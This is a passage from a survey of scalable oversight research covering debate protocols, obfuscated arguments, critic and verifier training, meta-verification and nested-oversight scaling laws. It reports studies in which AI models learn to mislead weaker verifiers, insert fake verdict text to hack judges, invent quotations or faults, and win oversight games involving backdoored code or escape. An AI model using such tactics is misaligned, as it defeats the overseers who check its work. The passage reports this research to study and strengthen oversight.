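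Hammond and Adam-Day point out that prover-verifier games train a powerful model to mislead a weaker one, and that this skill could carry over to manipulating people. Where both roles share weights, the model a developer wants to use as the helpful prover has also been trained to play the sneaky one.

Most of these games also need an answer key or reference solutions to label the verifier's training data, to check whether the sneaky model's answers are really wrong, and to decide whether an attack succeeded. Kirchner and colleagues hope that training on many subjects with known answers would carry over to subjects without them, but they used only one dataset. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) trains an 8-billion-parameter model to attack much larger reward models. Juneja and colleagues describe the method as relying on disagreement between reward models, which needs no answer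 key but can't expose a mistake that all the reward models share.

The provers in the mathematics and programming experiments could not use a search engine. A sneaky reasoner with one could mislead the verifier without writing anything false about its sources. For example, it could choose a query that returns only the article on the 1998 remake and quote that article accurately. The verifier would then have to notice that the article on the 1961 film is missing.

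## Debate before a judge

In debate, a second model earns reward when a judge decides against the reasoner, which gives it an incentive to point out what the reasoner left out, such as the article on the 1961 film. The judge can be a person or a model, and may be weaker than both debaters. Training needs no answer key because the judge's decision supplies the reward.

### The game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced this method. Two debaters each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information, and one debater's win is the other's loss. A developer trains the debaters by self-play and can afterwards use their answers without running a debate each time.

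Suppose debater A answers "Leeds" to the film question and debater B answers "Turin". A quotes the article that names Peter Colm as the director of *The Glass Harbour*. B replies that this article is about a 1998 film and the question asks about the 1961 one. If A insists that the article covers both films, B points to its first line, which gives the year. The judge reads that line and rules for B, without having to run a search or read either director's biography.

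Irving and colleagues' central claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The full case for an answer is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, but a debate follows only one path through it. A liar has to be ready to defend every branch, while the opponent can attack the weakest one. Irving and colleagues say that experiments are needed to determine whether this holds in any given setting. In their small experiment, debaters revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

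The pixels the debaters revealed were real, and Irving and colleagues stress that debate works only if debaters can't fake the evidence they reveal. For a search agent, this means software should insert the quoted passages so that a debater can't invent them.

### Narrowing a dispute to one step

A judge can settle a dispute that is too large to check directly if the debaters keep dividing it. Irving and colleagues use the example of counting primes. In the small version below, A claims there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six. A must split each disputed count between the two halves of its range, and B chooses which half to dispute.

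| Disputed range | A's count | How A divides it | B disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

The judge checks that each pair of counts adds up, then tests one number. Since 15 is 3 × 5, A loses. Doubling the range adds only one row, so a dispute about the primes up to a trillion would take about 40 rows. If A had given the true count at the start, B would have had no winning reply.

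Complexity theory gives a general version of this result. Let H be a judge that works in polynomial time, meaning that its effort grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If one model can offer H a proof to check, H can decide the questions in the class NP. With two opposed debaters, the answer to question q is "yes" if

there is an x₀ such that, for every x₁, there is an x₂ such that … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

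A chooses x₀, x₂ and so on to make the judge answer "yes", and B chooses the others to make it answer "no". A standard result is that every problem in PSPACE has this form when the number of turns can grow polynomially. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time. A polynomial-time judge can therefore decide any PSPACE question if A and B play optimally.

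Optimal play is a strong assumption. In the table, B has to know that the false count is in 9–16 rather than 1–8. Nobody could know that for a large enough range, so the theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call these results analogies and don't expect practical systems to solve all of PSPACE.

### When neither debater can find the flaw

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates, mostly about physics problems, in which people played both the debaters and the judge. They found ways to counter several tricks that dishonest debaters used. For example, they countered ambiguity with cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate, which doesn't know what has been said since. They could not find a way to counter what they call obfuscated arguments.

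An obfuscated argument is a long argument with a false step that neither debater can find. In a simplified example, everyone knows that a large number is the product of two primes, but nobody can factor it. The dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factor below some value X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without factoring the number.

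Barnes and Christiano also describe a general strategy for the dishonest debater. It picks a subclaim that sounds like something an honest debater would say, would support the wrong answer, and has about an even chance of being true. It then assumes the subclaim is true and repeats the process. After enough rounds, it is either defending something true or has collected so many false assumptions that it can use them to support almost anything.

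The honest debater can then say only that there is an error somewhere. But a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is sound, and the judge can't tell the two situations apart. Random checks don't help much, because checking 50 steps of a 1,000-step argument finds a single false step 5% of the time.

This limits debate to conclusions that the debaters could verify with their own computing power, a much smaller class than PSPACE. Barnes and Christiano add that experts often have good reason to be confident in an answer they cannot justify in steps a layperson could check. A debate cannot easily draw on such knowledge.

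### Writing out the whole argument

The first reply, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), removes the hidden steps. Debater A writes out the complete argument, B points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. The honest debater's work grows only slightly faster than the number of steps, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is.

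People disagree about many judgements, so a second protocol uses probabilities. Suppose A is reviewing studies on caffeine and learning, and excludes one for a methodological flaw. A must state how likely a person is to agree that the flaw exists, say 75%. If B objects, the judge asks a sample of people, and A wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

This works only if small errors do not build up. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that

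change in the final answer's probability < K × largest change in the probability of any one human judgement

for a modest K. The number of human judgements grows with K², but not with the length of the argument. A constant can still be large. With K = 1, the formula in their protocol calls for about 20 million samples of human judgement on the disputed step, so the result establishes a principle more than a practical procedure.

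The protocol also requires that a complete argument exist that people could check and that is short enough for A to write out. The debaters must predict human judgements very accurately, and those judgements may vary but must not be systematically wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave the case of a mistaken judge as an open problem.

Having to write everything out is a serious limit. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a model's own computation may be short while the version a person could follow is too long to produce. The full argument for the film question takes only a handful of steps, but the one for a report that draws on hundreds of conflicting documents could be very long.

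### Betting on where the errors are

The second reply goes back to dividing the dispute, but changes what the opponent has to do. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), a prover answers the question and breaks the answer into subclaims. An estimator says how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover picks one to examine further and bets that the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. In later rounds, the subclaim is divided in turn, and the estimator's new probabilities must be consistent with the old ones. In the last round, human judgement settles the bet:

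prover's reward = direction of the bet × (truth − estimate)

The direction is +1 for "too low" and −1 for "too high", and truth is 1 or 0. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

Suppose the prover makes ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and rates the overall conclusion, which needs all ten, as false. If the prover bets that a particular subclaim is more than 90% likely to be true, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, which averages to zero. The prover therefore no longer benefits from obfuscation, even though the estimator hasn't found the false subclaim.

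But this method also lets an estimator cast doubt on a sound argument by lowering many probabilities slightly. The protocol therefore favours an honest prover only when the argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, when each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies support. Overturning the majority takes errors in a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4. For a proof with ten necessary steps, ρ is 10, because a one-in-ten chance of error at each step can guarantee an error somewhere.

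The main theorem, for a debate with d levels of division, has two parts:

completeness: an honest prover with a stable argument earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average

soundness: against a suitable estimator, any prover earns at most (its share of right answers)/ρ^(d+1) + η on average

where η is a small error that the estimator can reduce with more computation. The rewards shrink quickly. With three levels, 1/ρ^(d+1) is 1/256 when ρ is 4 and 1/10,000 when ρ is 10, so training on fragile arguments would take a very large number of debates.

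The honest prover must also be able to answer every subclaim it uses. If it can't, or if its only argument is unstable, the protocol rejects the argument even when the conclusion is true. Rejecting a true conclusion is safer than accepting a false one, but this requirement rules out a lot of mathematics. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could settle mathematical subclaims with machine-checked proofs instead.

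The soundness result shows that a good estimator exists, using not much more computation than the prover if the number of subclaims per round is small. But the procedure that constructs this estimator needs the true answers, so developers can't run it and have to hope that training finds something similar. The guarantee also holds only on average over questions, and it assumes that the final human judgement is right. The July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier version, which had defined stability differently.

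*Avoiding Obfuscation* keeps two competing models. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) instead looks for efficient single-prover protocols for computations that consult an outside source, such as human judgement.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Early experiments with language models gave mixed results. Khan and colleagues (2024) found gains from debate when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found weaker gains, or none, when the judge had the same information as the debaters. Part of the earlier benefit may therefore have come from debaters quoting passages the judge needed.

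*Debate Helps Weak Judges* tests the harder case, in which the judge sees the whole task and the proposed answer. A proposer solves a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and the same model, acting as critic, says whether it agrees. The two argue for two rounds, and a weaker judge then decides whether the answer is correct. The baseline is consultancy, in which the proposer argues for its answer unopposed. Because the proposer chose that answer itself, this baseline is fairer than consultancy in which a model is assigned a false answer to defend.

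The score is macro-F1, the average of an F1 score for "correct" verdicts and one for "incorrect" verdicts, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. The last two columns give the share of the judge's accurate verdicts for which it did its own checking.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy, points | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
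| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The last two differences could be due to chance. The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt, because consultancy did better with that prompt.

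In the three pairings where debate helped, it lowered the false acceptance rate by 7.3 to 10.0 points and hardly changed the false rejection rate. Reducing false acceptances is more valuable for training, because rewarding a wrong answer makes the model give it more often. On the programming problems, running two consultants instead of one did not close the gap with debate, so the benefit there came from the criticism and not simply from more computation.

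Two things separated the pairings that gained from those that did not. First, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the two failures, the critic had almost no lead over a judge that saw only the task and the answer. In all five pairings the critic was better at checking answers than at producing them, so that alone was not enough. Second, the judge had to check the critic's claims, which on the film question means opening the article to look at the year. The judges in the two failures more often just summarised the disagreement.

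This rule is plausible but not established, because it rests on only five pairings. In each pairing, the two conditions either both held or both failed, so the experiment can't show whether one would be enough. The rule is still useful because a developer can measure both conditions on a sample of tasks before using debate to supply rewards. It also implies that the critic's accuracy limits the judge's. In the successful pairings, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's, so a judge that relies on a critic will also accept most of the errors the critic misses. The critics' mistakes were mostly approvals of wrong answers.

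Rebuttals made no measurable difference. On the successful pairings, judges who saw only the opening statements gave the same verdict as those who saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. For labelling answers, a developer could therefore get the benefit from just one answer, one critique and one verdict. This differs from the theory, in which most of the benefit comes from the back-and-forth.

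### People and models as judges

The original debate proposal used human judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared human judges with AI models on ten little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as supersonic aviation. The researchers wrote one true and one false statement for each of 100 subtopics. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of the statements, with three turns of up to 100 words. Judges chose between the statements before and after reading the debate.

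The study had 507 human participants across five conditions, and each participant read only one debate or consultation. About half started with a false general belief about the subject, such as that supersonic airliners never existed, so the experiment could detect changes of mind in both directions.

| Judge | Before | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
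| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. People who read a consultation instead went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

These figures support human debate less strongly than the title suggests. The percentages imply about 92 people in the debate condition, so their final accuracy isn't clearly above the 50% expected from guessing. They also started ten points below the consultancy group, and some of their improvement could come from unlucky first guesses returning to chance. The models had probably learned many of the facts in training and had little room to improve.

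To make that comparison fairer, Carro and colleagues also instructed the judge models to start from a true or a false general belief. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o's by seven points. Claude Sonnet 4 did not improve overall, and its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it started from a false belief. The researchers told the judges both to hold the belief and to revise it for good reasons, so some of these results may reflect how each model handles conflicting instructions. Still, the effect of debate varied widely from one model to another, which is a reason for caution about replacing human judges with cheaper models.

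### Discussions that end in a vote

Some researchers use "debate" for a different procedure, in which several models discuss a question and the majority answer wins. There is no separate judge, and no model is rewarded for exposing another's mistake. This kind of discussion can improve answers, but it has no specific safeguard against an error that most of the models share.

In Carro and colleagues' experiments, three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 read a debate and then discussed it. Those in the minority changed their answers 25.1% of the time, and those in the majority 8.2%. Outnumbered judges who were correct gave up the right answer 25.8% of the time, while incorrect ones adopted it 17.7% of the time. When the copies had to reach agreement, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%.

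Panels of seven judges drawn from five different models did better, with accuracy rising from 58.3% to 64.3% through discussion, although the judges' different personas may also have contributed. Human judges did best when they skipped discussion and their independent votes were combined, weighted by confidence. With this method, their accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. A jury replaces the single judge in this setup, but the debaters still argue opposing sides.

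### Training the debaters

A judge that does well on ordinary debates may do badly once the debaters have been trained to persuade it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, using difficult competition-style mathematics. One model, comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both the generator, which wrote a solution, and the critic, which argued that the solution was wrong. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each debate eight times and did not change during training. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the generator, it received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. The researchers used the answer key only to measure the results.

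| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution alone | 72.6% | Falls |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% | Holds |
| Answer key | 77.3% | Holds |

The higher peak recovers 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. The last column matters more, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop training there.

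Without a critic, the generator learned to manipulate the judge by inserting text that imitated the judge's own verdict or a critic's concession. About 90% of its solutions contained such text by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, these tricks did not appear, and the judge's verdicts kept most of their correlation with the truth.

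In early runs, the critic won almost every debate by writing at great length, which persuaded the judge. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to between 50 and 150 words, and they think that without a restriction like this, debate training leads to hacking the judge by default. But some real errors take more than 150 words to explain.

Even with the limit, the critic learned to argue for rejection rather than assess solutions fairly. One version of its prompt included an instruction to confirm correct solutions, which it often followed early in training. By the end it rarely did, because it earned reward only when the judge rejected the solution. It correctly pointed out steps that the generator had skipped, but it also quibbled about the wording of problems.

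When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its reasoning and limiting it to 50 words, the critic invented quotations and the judge often accepted them. Letting the generator rebut the critique then raised accuracy nearly to the level reached with the stronger judge. Rebuttals had not helped the stronger judge, which fits the finding in *Debate Helps Weak Judges*. They may be worth adding mainly when the judge can't check a critique by itself.

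In preliminary runs, critics that did not train alongside the generator brought no improvement over the judge alone. This is consistent with the evidence from RLAC that a frozen critic loses its usefulness as the reasoner adapts.

Kenton and colleagues also used the answer key to reward a critic for convincing the judge of the truth. This critic learned slowly, even though another critic trained only to classify solutions did so accurately. The researchers suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or that its verdicts were too noisy to learn from. If so, improving the judge may help more than improving the critic.

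Other training experiments have had mixed results. Carro and colleagues report that Arnesen and colleagues (2024) improved judges' accuracy by training debaters through self-play. Kenton and colleagues describe a study by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which the generator became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. The tasks may explain the difference, since Wells and colleagues used easier problems that their model could already mostly solve and judge.

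A judge trained to reason can still be fooled. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained against reasoning judges wrote adversarial outputs that also earned high scores from a stronger judge that had not been used to reward them. The same approach worked on a widely used benchmark. A second judge is therefore weak protection if it shares the first one's weaknesses. These experiments had no critic to expose the tricks. For debate, Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work by Voudouris and colleagues (2026), who show that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and suggest diverse juries as a partial remedy.

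### What a safety case would need

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl and colleagues (2025) sketched one in which debate training makes an AI system honest. *Debate Helps Weak Judges* summarises the argument as depending on debate to provide a reward that developers can trust, and on assumptions about convergence (whether training settles on good strategies), exploration (whether training tries enough strategies to find them) and obfuscated arguments.

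The evidence supports these assumptions unevenly. Kenton and colleagues' rewards remained informative only when there was a word limit and the problems had definite answers. Their training stabilized after about 40% of the run, with neither role improving consistently against earlier or later versions of the other and no clear cycling between the two. However, accuracy remained below the level achieved with an answer key.

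To test exploration, they instructed the generator to give wrong answers and found that training overrode the instruction. This is a mild test, because a model that had learned to deceive and avoided trying honest strategies during training might behave differently. Prover-estimator debate, the answer to obfuscated arguments, is still theoretical, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave turning it into a method for training language models to future work. They also write that the safety case has many more gaps to fill.

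### Incentives in debate and in joint training

Both approaches train a checker against a reasoner, but they reward it for different things. RLAC falls between TANGO and debate.

| | TANGO | RLAC | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives the verdict | The verifier | An outside validator | The judge |
| What earns the checker reward | Agreeing with the answer key | Naming an error that the validator confirms | The judge rejecting the answer |
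| What earns the reasoner reward | A correct answer and approved steps | The objection failing | The judge accepting the answer |
| Truth needed in training | An answer key | Facts to test each objection | None beyond the judge's own judgement |

Unlike a verifier rewarded by an answer key, a debate critic has no reason to approve correct work, which is why Kenton and colleagues' critic stopped conceding. An operator should therefore not treat the critic's objection as a verdict, and needs to keep a competent judge in the system after training, whereas TANGO's verifier can work alone. ARR's verifier can gain by withholding help from the reasoner, but a debate critic does no harm by saving its objection for the judge, because its whole task is to persuade the judge.

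Debate has an advantage against collusion. The two rewards always add up to the same amount, so the debaters can't both gain by going easy on each other. A critic would lose reward by growing more lenient, as Luo and colleagues observed cooperating agents doing. In the empty-solution loop that Singh and colleagues found, the generator would lose as much reward as the critic gained from the easy rejection. The remaining danger is that either debater manipulates the judge, as both did in Kenton and colleagues' experiments.

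The approaches differ most when the reasoner and the checker share an error. Suppose both believe a film database that wrongly lists Colm as the director of the 1961 original. In joint training with an answer key, "Leeds" scores zero and the verifier loses reward for approving it, so training pushes both models away from the mistake. In RLAC, the validator would catch the error, but only if the critic questioned that claim. In debate, the critic would object to something, because it earns reward whenever the answer is rejected, but it would have no reason to pick the database entry. The judge would either accept "Leeds" or reject it for a bad reason.

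The answer key helps only during training, and even then it doesn't catch mistakes that leave the final answer right. On a new question, a jointly trained verifier that relies on the database will approve "Leeds" as readily as a debate judge would. In both schemes, someone has to consult a second source to catch the error. If the developer gives a debate critic its own search engine, the critic at least has an incentive to look for one, because a contradictory source is the best objection it could find.

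## Checking the checker: recursive oversight

A critic that produces a contradictory source has given a true reason for its objection, but few of the rewards described so far require a true reason. TANGO's verifier, for example, could earn full reward for rejecting "Leeds" on the false grounds that the biography gives Colm's birthplace as Bradford. The obvious remedy is for a person or another system to check the verifier's reasons. That check can also be wrong, so a developer has to decide how many levels of checking to add and what to put at the top.

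### Faults that are not there

Early work found that critic models both help and mislead people. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), people who read a model's critiques of an answer found more flaws in it in about the same time. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), contractors planted subtle bugs in ChatGPT's code, then ranked critiques of it. Longer critiques were more likely to include invented bugs and trivial complaints.

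Newer models still invent faults. The twelve models in *RTLReviewBench* each reviewed 114 correct hardware modules and 114 faulty ones. Together they rejected correct modules 325 times and accepted faulty ones 59 times. They often misapplied a rule of the hardware language or added a requirement that was not in the specification. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rightly flagged a module with a faulty reset, but they blamed legal syntax and never mentioned the reset.

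The same problem appears on a larger scale in mathematical proofs. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 888 model-written proofs and had experts locate the errors. They scored eleven models first on their verdicts alone, then on whether their reasons also matched the experts'. The table shows four models' results on invalid proofs.

| Model | Right verdict | Right verdict and reasons |
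|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9% | 35.0% |

The average drop across the eleven models was 12.3 points. The models that rejected the most invalid proofs generally had the largest drops. About a quarter of GPT-5.5-xhigh's correct rejections had inadequate reasons, compared with about a twelfth of Claude Opus 4.8's. Most models were better at accepting valid proofs than at rejecting invalid ones, the opposite of the pattern in hardware review, so a developer can't assume that a verifier will err in the same direction on a new task.

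### Rewarding true reasons: DeepSeekMath-V2

The most fully described remedy comes from Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. They train a verifier to read a proof, list its faults and score it 1 if it is complete, 0.5 if it has minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it is fatally flawed. Their first reward was

verifier reward = R_format × R_score, where R_score = 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

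R_format is 1 if the response has the required layout and 0 otherwise. Shao and colleagues point out that a verifier could earn full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score and inventing the faults. They therefore added meta-verification, a second check on whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. Experts graded a sample of the verifier's analyses, and a meta-verifier learned to reproduce their grades. Its grade, R_meta, then became a third factor:

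verifier reward = R_format × R_score × R_meta

Suppose a proof is fatally flawed, so the expert's score is 0. The values of R_meta below are invented.

| Verifier's analysis | Its score | R_score | R_meta | First reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the real flaw | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Invents a flaw | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Finds the real flaw but calls it minor | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
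| Finds nothing wrong | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average quality of the verifier's analyses, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. Some of the rise could be reward hacking, because the verifier was trained to get high ratings from the meta-verifier.

Other studies also favour the method. *CAPE* (2025) reports that verifiers invented issues 19% of the time without meta-verification and 4% with it. Kong and colleagues trained one verifier on verdicts alone and another on verdicts and reasons. The verifier trained on both rejected 72.1% of invalid proofs, compared with 67.3% for the other, so rewarding true reasons also improved the verdicts. The test used only 94 proofs, however, so the difference is only a few proofs. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) found that training worked better when image verifiers drew a box around the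 fault than when they explained it in words, perhaps because a box leaves less room for interpretation.

### Keeping the verifier ahead of the proof writer

The verifier's score is also the reward for a model that writes proofs. Shao and colleagues noticed that this writer, when asked to assess its own proof, tended to call it correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore made it write a self-assessment after each proof and rewarded both:

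writer's reward = R_format × (0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score)

The self-assessment score is high when the writer's own score matches the verifier's and the faults it lists are real. If the verifier catches the flaw in a wrong proof, the writer earns up to 0.24 for marking the proof as wrong and 0 for marking it as correct. If the verifier misses the flaw, the writer earns up to 0.76 for marking the proof as wrong and up to 1 for marking it as correct. By this arithmetic, admitting a flaw earns a higher expected reward only if the verifier catches it more than half the time, so the writer's honesty depends on the verifier continuing to catch flaws as the writer improves.

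To keep up, the verifier needs labels for ever harder proofs. Shao and colleagues automated the labelling as follows:

1. The verifier analyses each new proof n times.
2. Each analysis that reports faults goes through m rounds of meta-verification, and counts as valid if a majority confirm it.
3. If at least k valid analyses give the lowest score that any analysis gave, that score becomes the label.
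4. If no reported fault survives, the label is 1. In unclear cases, the developers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

This assumes that confirming a reported fault is easier than finding it, which is plausible because the analysis already points to the step. It also assumes that many attempts will find what one attempt misses. If a single analysis has a 10% chance of spotting a flaw, 64 independent analyses all miss it only 0.1% of the time.

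However, repeated analyses by one model are not independent. In *RTLReviewBench*, three models each reviewed every module five times. Each model gave the same verdict all five times on 93% to 94% of modules, and majority voting did not improve accuracy. Repetition worked better on proofs. When Kong and colleagues accepted a proof only if it passed all eight separate checks, correct rejections rose from 77.0% to 85.0%, while correct acceptances fell by two points. Repetition can help only with flaws that the verifier notices at least some of the time. If the verifier never notices a flaw, Shao and colleagues' procedure would label the proof as correct, and the next verifier would learn to accept it.

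In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. Shao and colleagues write that the labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but give no figure. The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Experts marked these proofs, so the results do not depend on the verifier's own scores. They came from a very large search, with 64 candidate proofs per problem, 64 analyses of each, and up to 16 rounds of revision. The results are good evidence that the whole system works, but they don't measure how often a single check is wrong.

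### Three proposals for adding levels

DeepSeekMath-V2 has two levels of checking above the proof writer. Older proposals extend the idea to tasks that nobody can judge unaided.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed learning a reward from people's judgements and training an agent to maximise it. The recursive version, as the survey *AI Alignment* (2023) describes it, starts with an agent A₀ trained on human feedback alone. People then use A₀ to help them judge a harder task, and their assisted judgements train A₁, which helps them judge a still harder one, and so on. For example, A₀ might learn to tell which film an article is about. People could then use it to judge a long report on a director's career that cites hundreds of articles.

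Iterated amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) introduced in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, produces answers instead of judgements. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a simple version. A person answers a question with help from a model M, which can answer parts of it. M is then trained to imitate their joint answers, and the person uses the improved M to answer harder questions. For the film question, the person might ask M who directed the 1961 film and where that director was born, then combine the two replies. If M replies "Colm", the person's answer will be wrong, and M will learn to repeat the mistake.

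Christiano and colleagues trained models without an external reward, and the models learned complex behaviour efficiently on algorithmic tasks. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) say they know of no leading system trained with this method. They attribute this to the cost of having a person divide up every task, and expect that some tasks will eventually be too complex for people to divide.

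*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether criticising a critique is easier than criticising the original work. One person reads two answers to a question, criticises them and gives an answer. Another reads two such critiques and does the same, and a third reads two critiques of critiques. The study recruited 32 graduates and used 64 multiple-choice questions per subject.

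| What the person reads | English accuracy | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 49.1% | 66.3% |
| Two answers | 58.1% | 82.5% |
| Two critiques | 60.9% | 90.6% |
| Two critiques of critiques | 67.2% | 93.8% |

The last row requires about seven people's work, so it is fair to compare it with a majority vote of seven direct answers. Those votes scored 57.0% and 85.9%, which suggests that the critiques added something beyond extra effort. The benefit of the last level is less certain because its gain in mathematics is only two questions.

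When people supervised a stronger model, extra levels of critique helped less. On harder mathematics questions, people alone scored 43.8% and Qwen2.5-72B scored 63.3%. People scored 68.8% after reading two of the model's answers, 70.3% after also reading its critiques, and 65.6% after reading a further level of critique. Wen and colleagues had also removed every question that the model always got right or always got wrong, so the test excluded the model's consistent errors, which a supervisor most needs to catch.

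The method mostly failed when models filled every level. On questions that Qwen2.5-14B found difficult, it chose the right answer 55.5% of the time when one of the two answers it read was right, and 1.1% when both were wrong. Two levels further up, it still recovered from two wrong inputs only 1.3% of the time. These models are small and old, and newer ones may do better. But the result shows how a shared error survives repeated critique. If both answers to the film question are "Leeds", a critic is likely to take their agreement as confirmation, and every later critic then sees more agreement.

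### How a chain of overseers adds up

In recursive reward modelling and amplification, each level depends on the one below. If each level succeeds with probability p when the level below it succeeds, all n levels succeed with probability pⁿ.

| Levels | p = 0.99 | p = 0.95 | p = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 3 | 97% | 86% | 73% |
| 5 | 95% | 77% | 59% |
| 10 | 90% | 60% | 35% |

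For five levels to succeed 90% of the time, each has to succeed about 98% of the time.

More levels can still help, because each one then has a smaller gap in ability to bridge. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) study this trade-off in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They treat oversight as a game between a guard and an attacker, and give both Elo ratings:

guard's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((attacker's rating − guard's rating) / 400))

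In nested oversight, a trusted model, the guard, oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. An attacker rated 400 points above the guard wins ten times as often as the guard does. In one of the paper's examples, the target is 500 points above the first guard in general ability and 300 points above it at the oversight game. The figures below are calculated from the paper's formula.

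| Steps | Chance per step | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| 2 | 42.9% | 18.4% |
| 3 | 54.8% | 16.4% |
| 10 | 70.3% | 3.0% |

Two steps are best in this example, where the guard has an advantage over an attacker of equal general ability. When the attacker has the advantage, a single step appears to be best, and intermediate overseers only add chances to fail.

Engels and colleagues measured ratings in four games and calculated the success rate for a target 400 points above the first guard in general ability, using the best number of steps.

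| Game | Guard's task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the secret killer in a group | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right side after hearing both | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot malicious behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

The rates generally fall as the gap widens. Debate's rate of 51.7% is much higher than the others, but it is barely better than chance, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

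These figures are rough. The models in the experiments differed by at most 274 points in general ability, so the estimates for a 400-point gap extend the fitted lines beyond the data. The attackers were ordinary models prompted to deceive, and the games were simple. Engels and colleagues also measured each step separately and warn that in real oversight, errors at one step may affect the next.

### When overseers share errors

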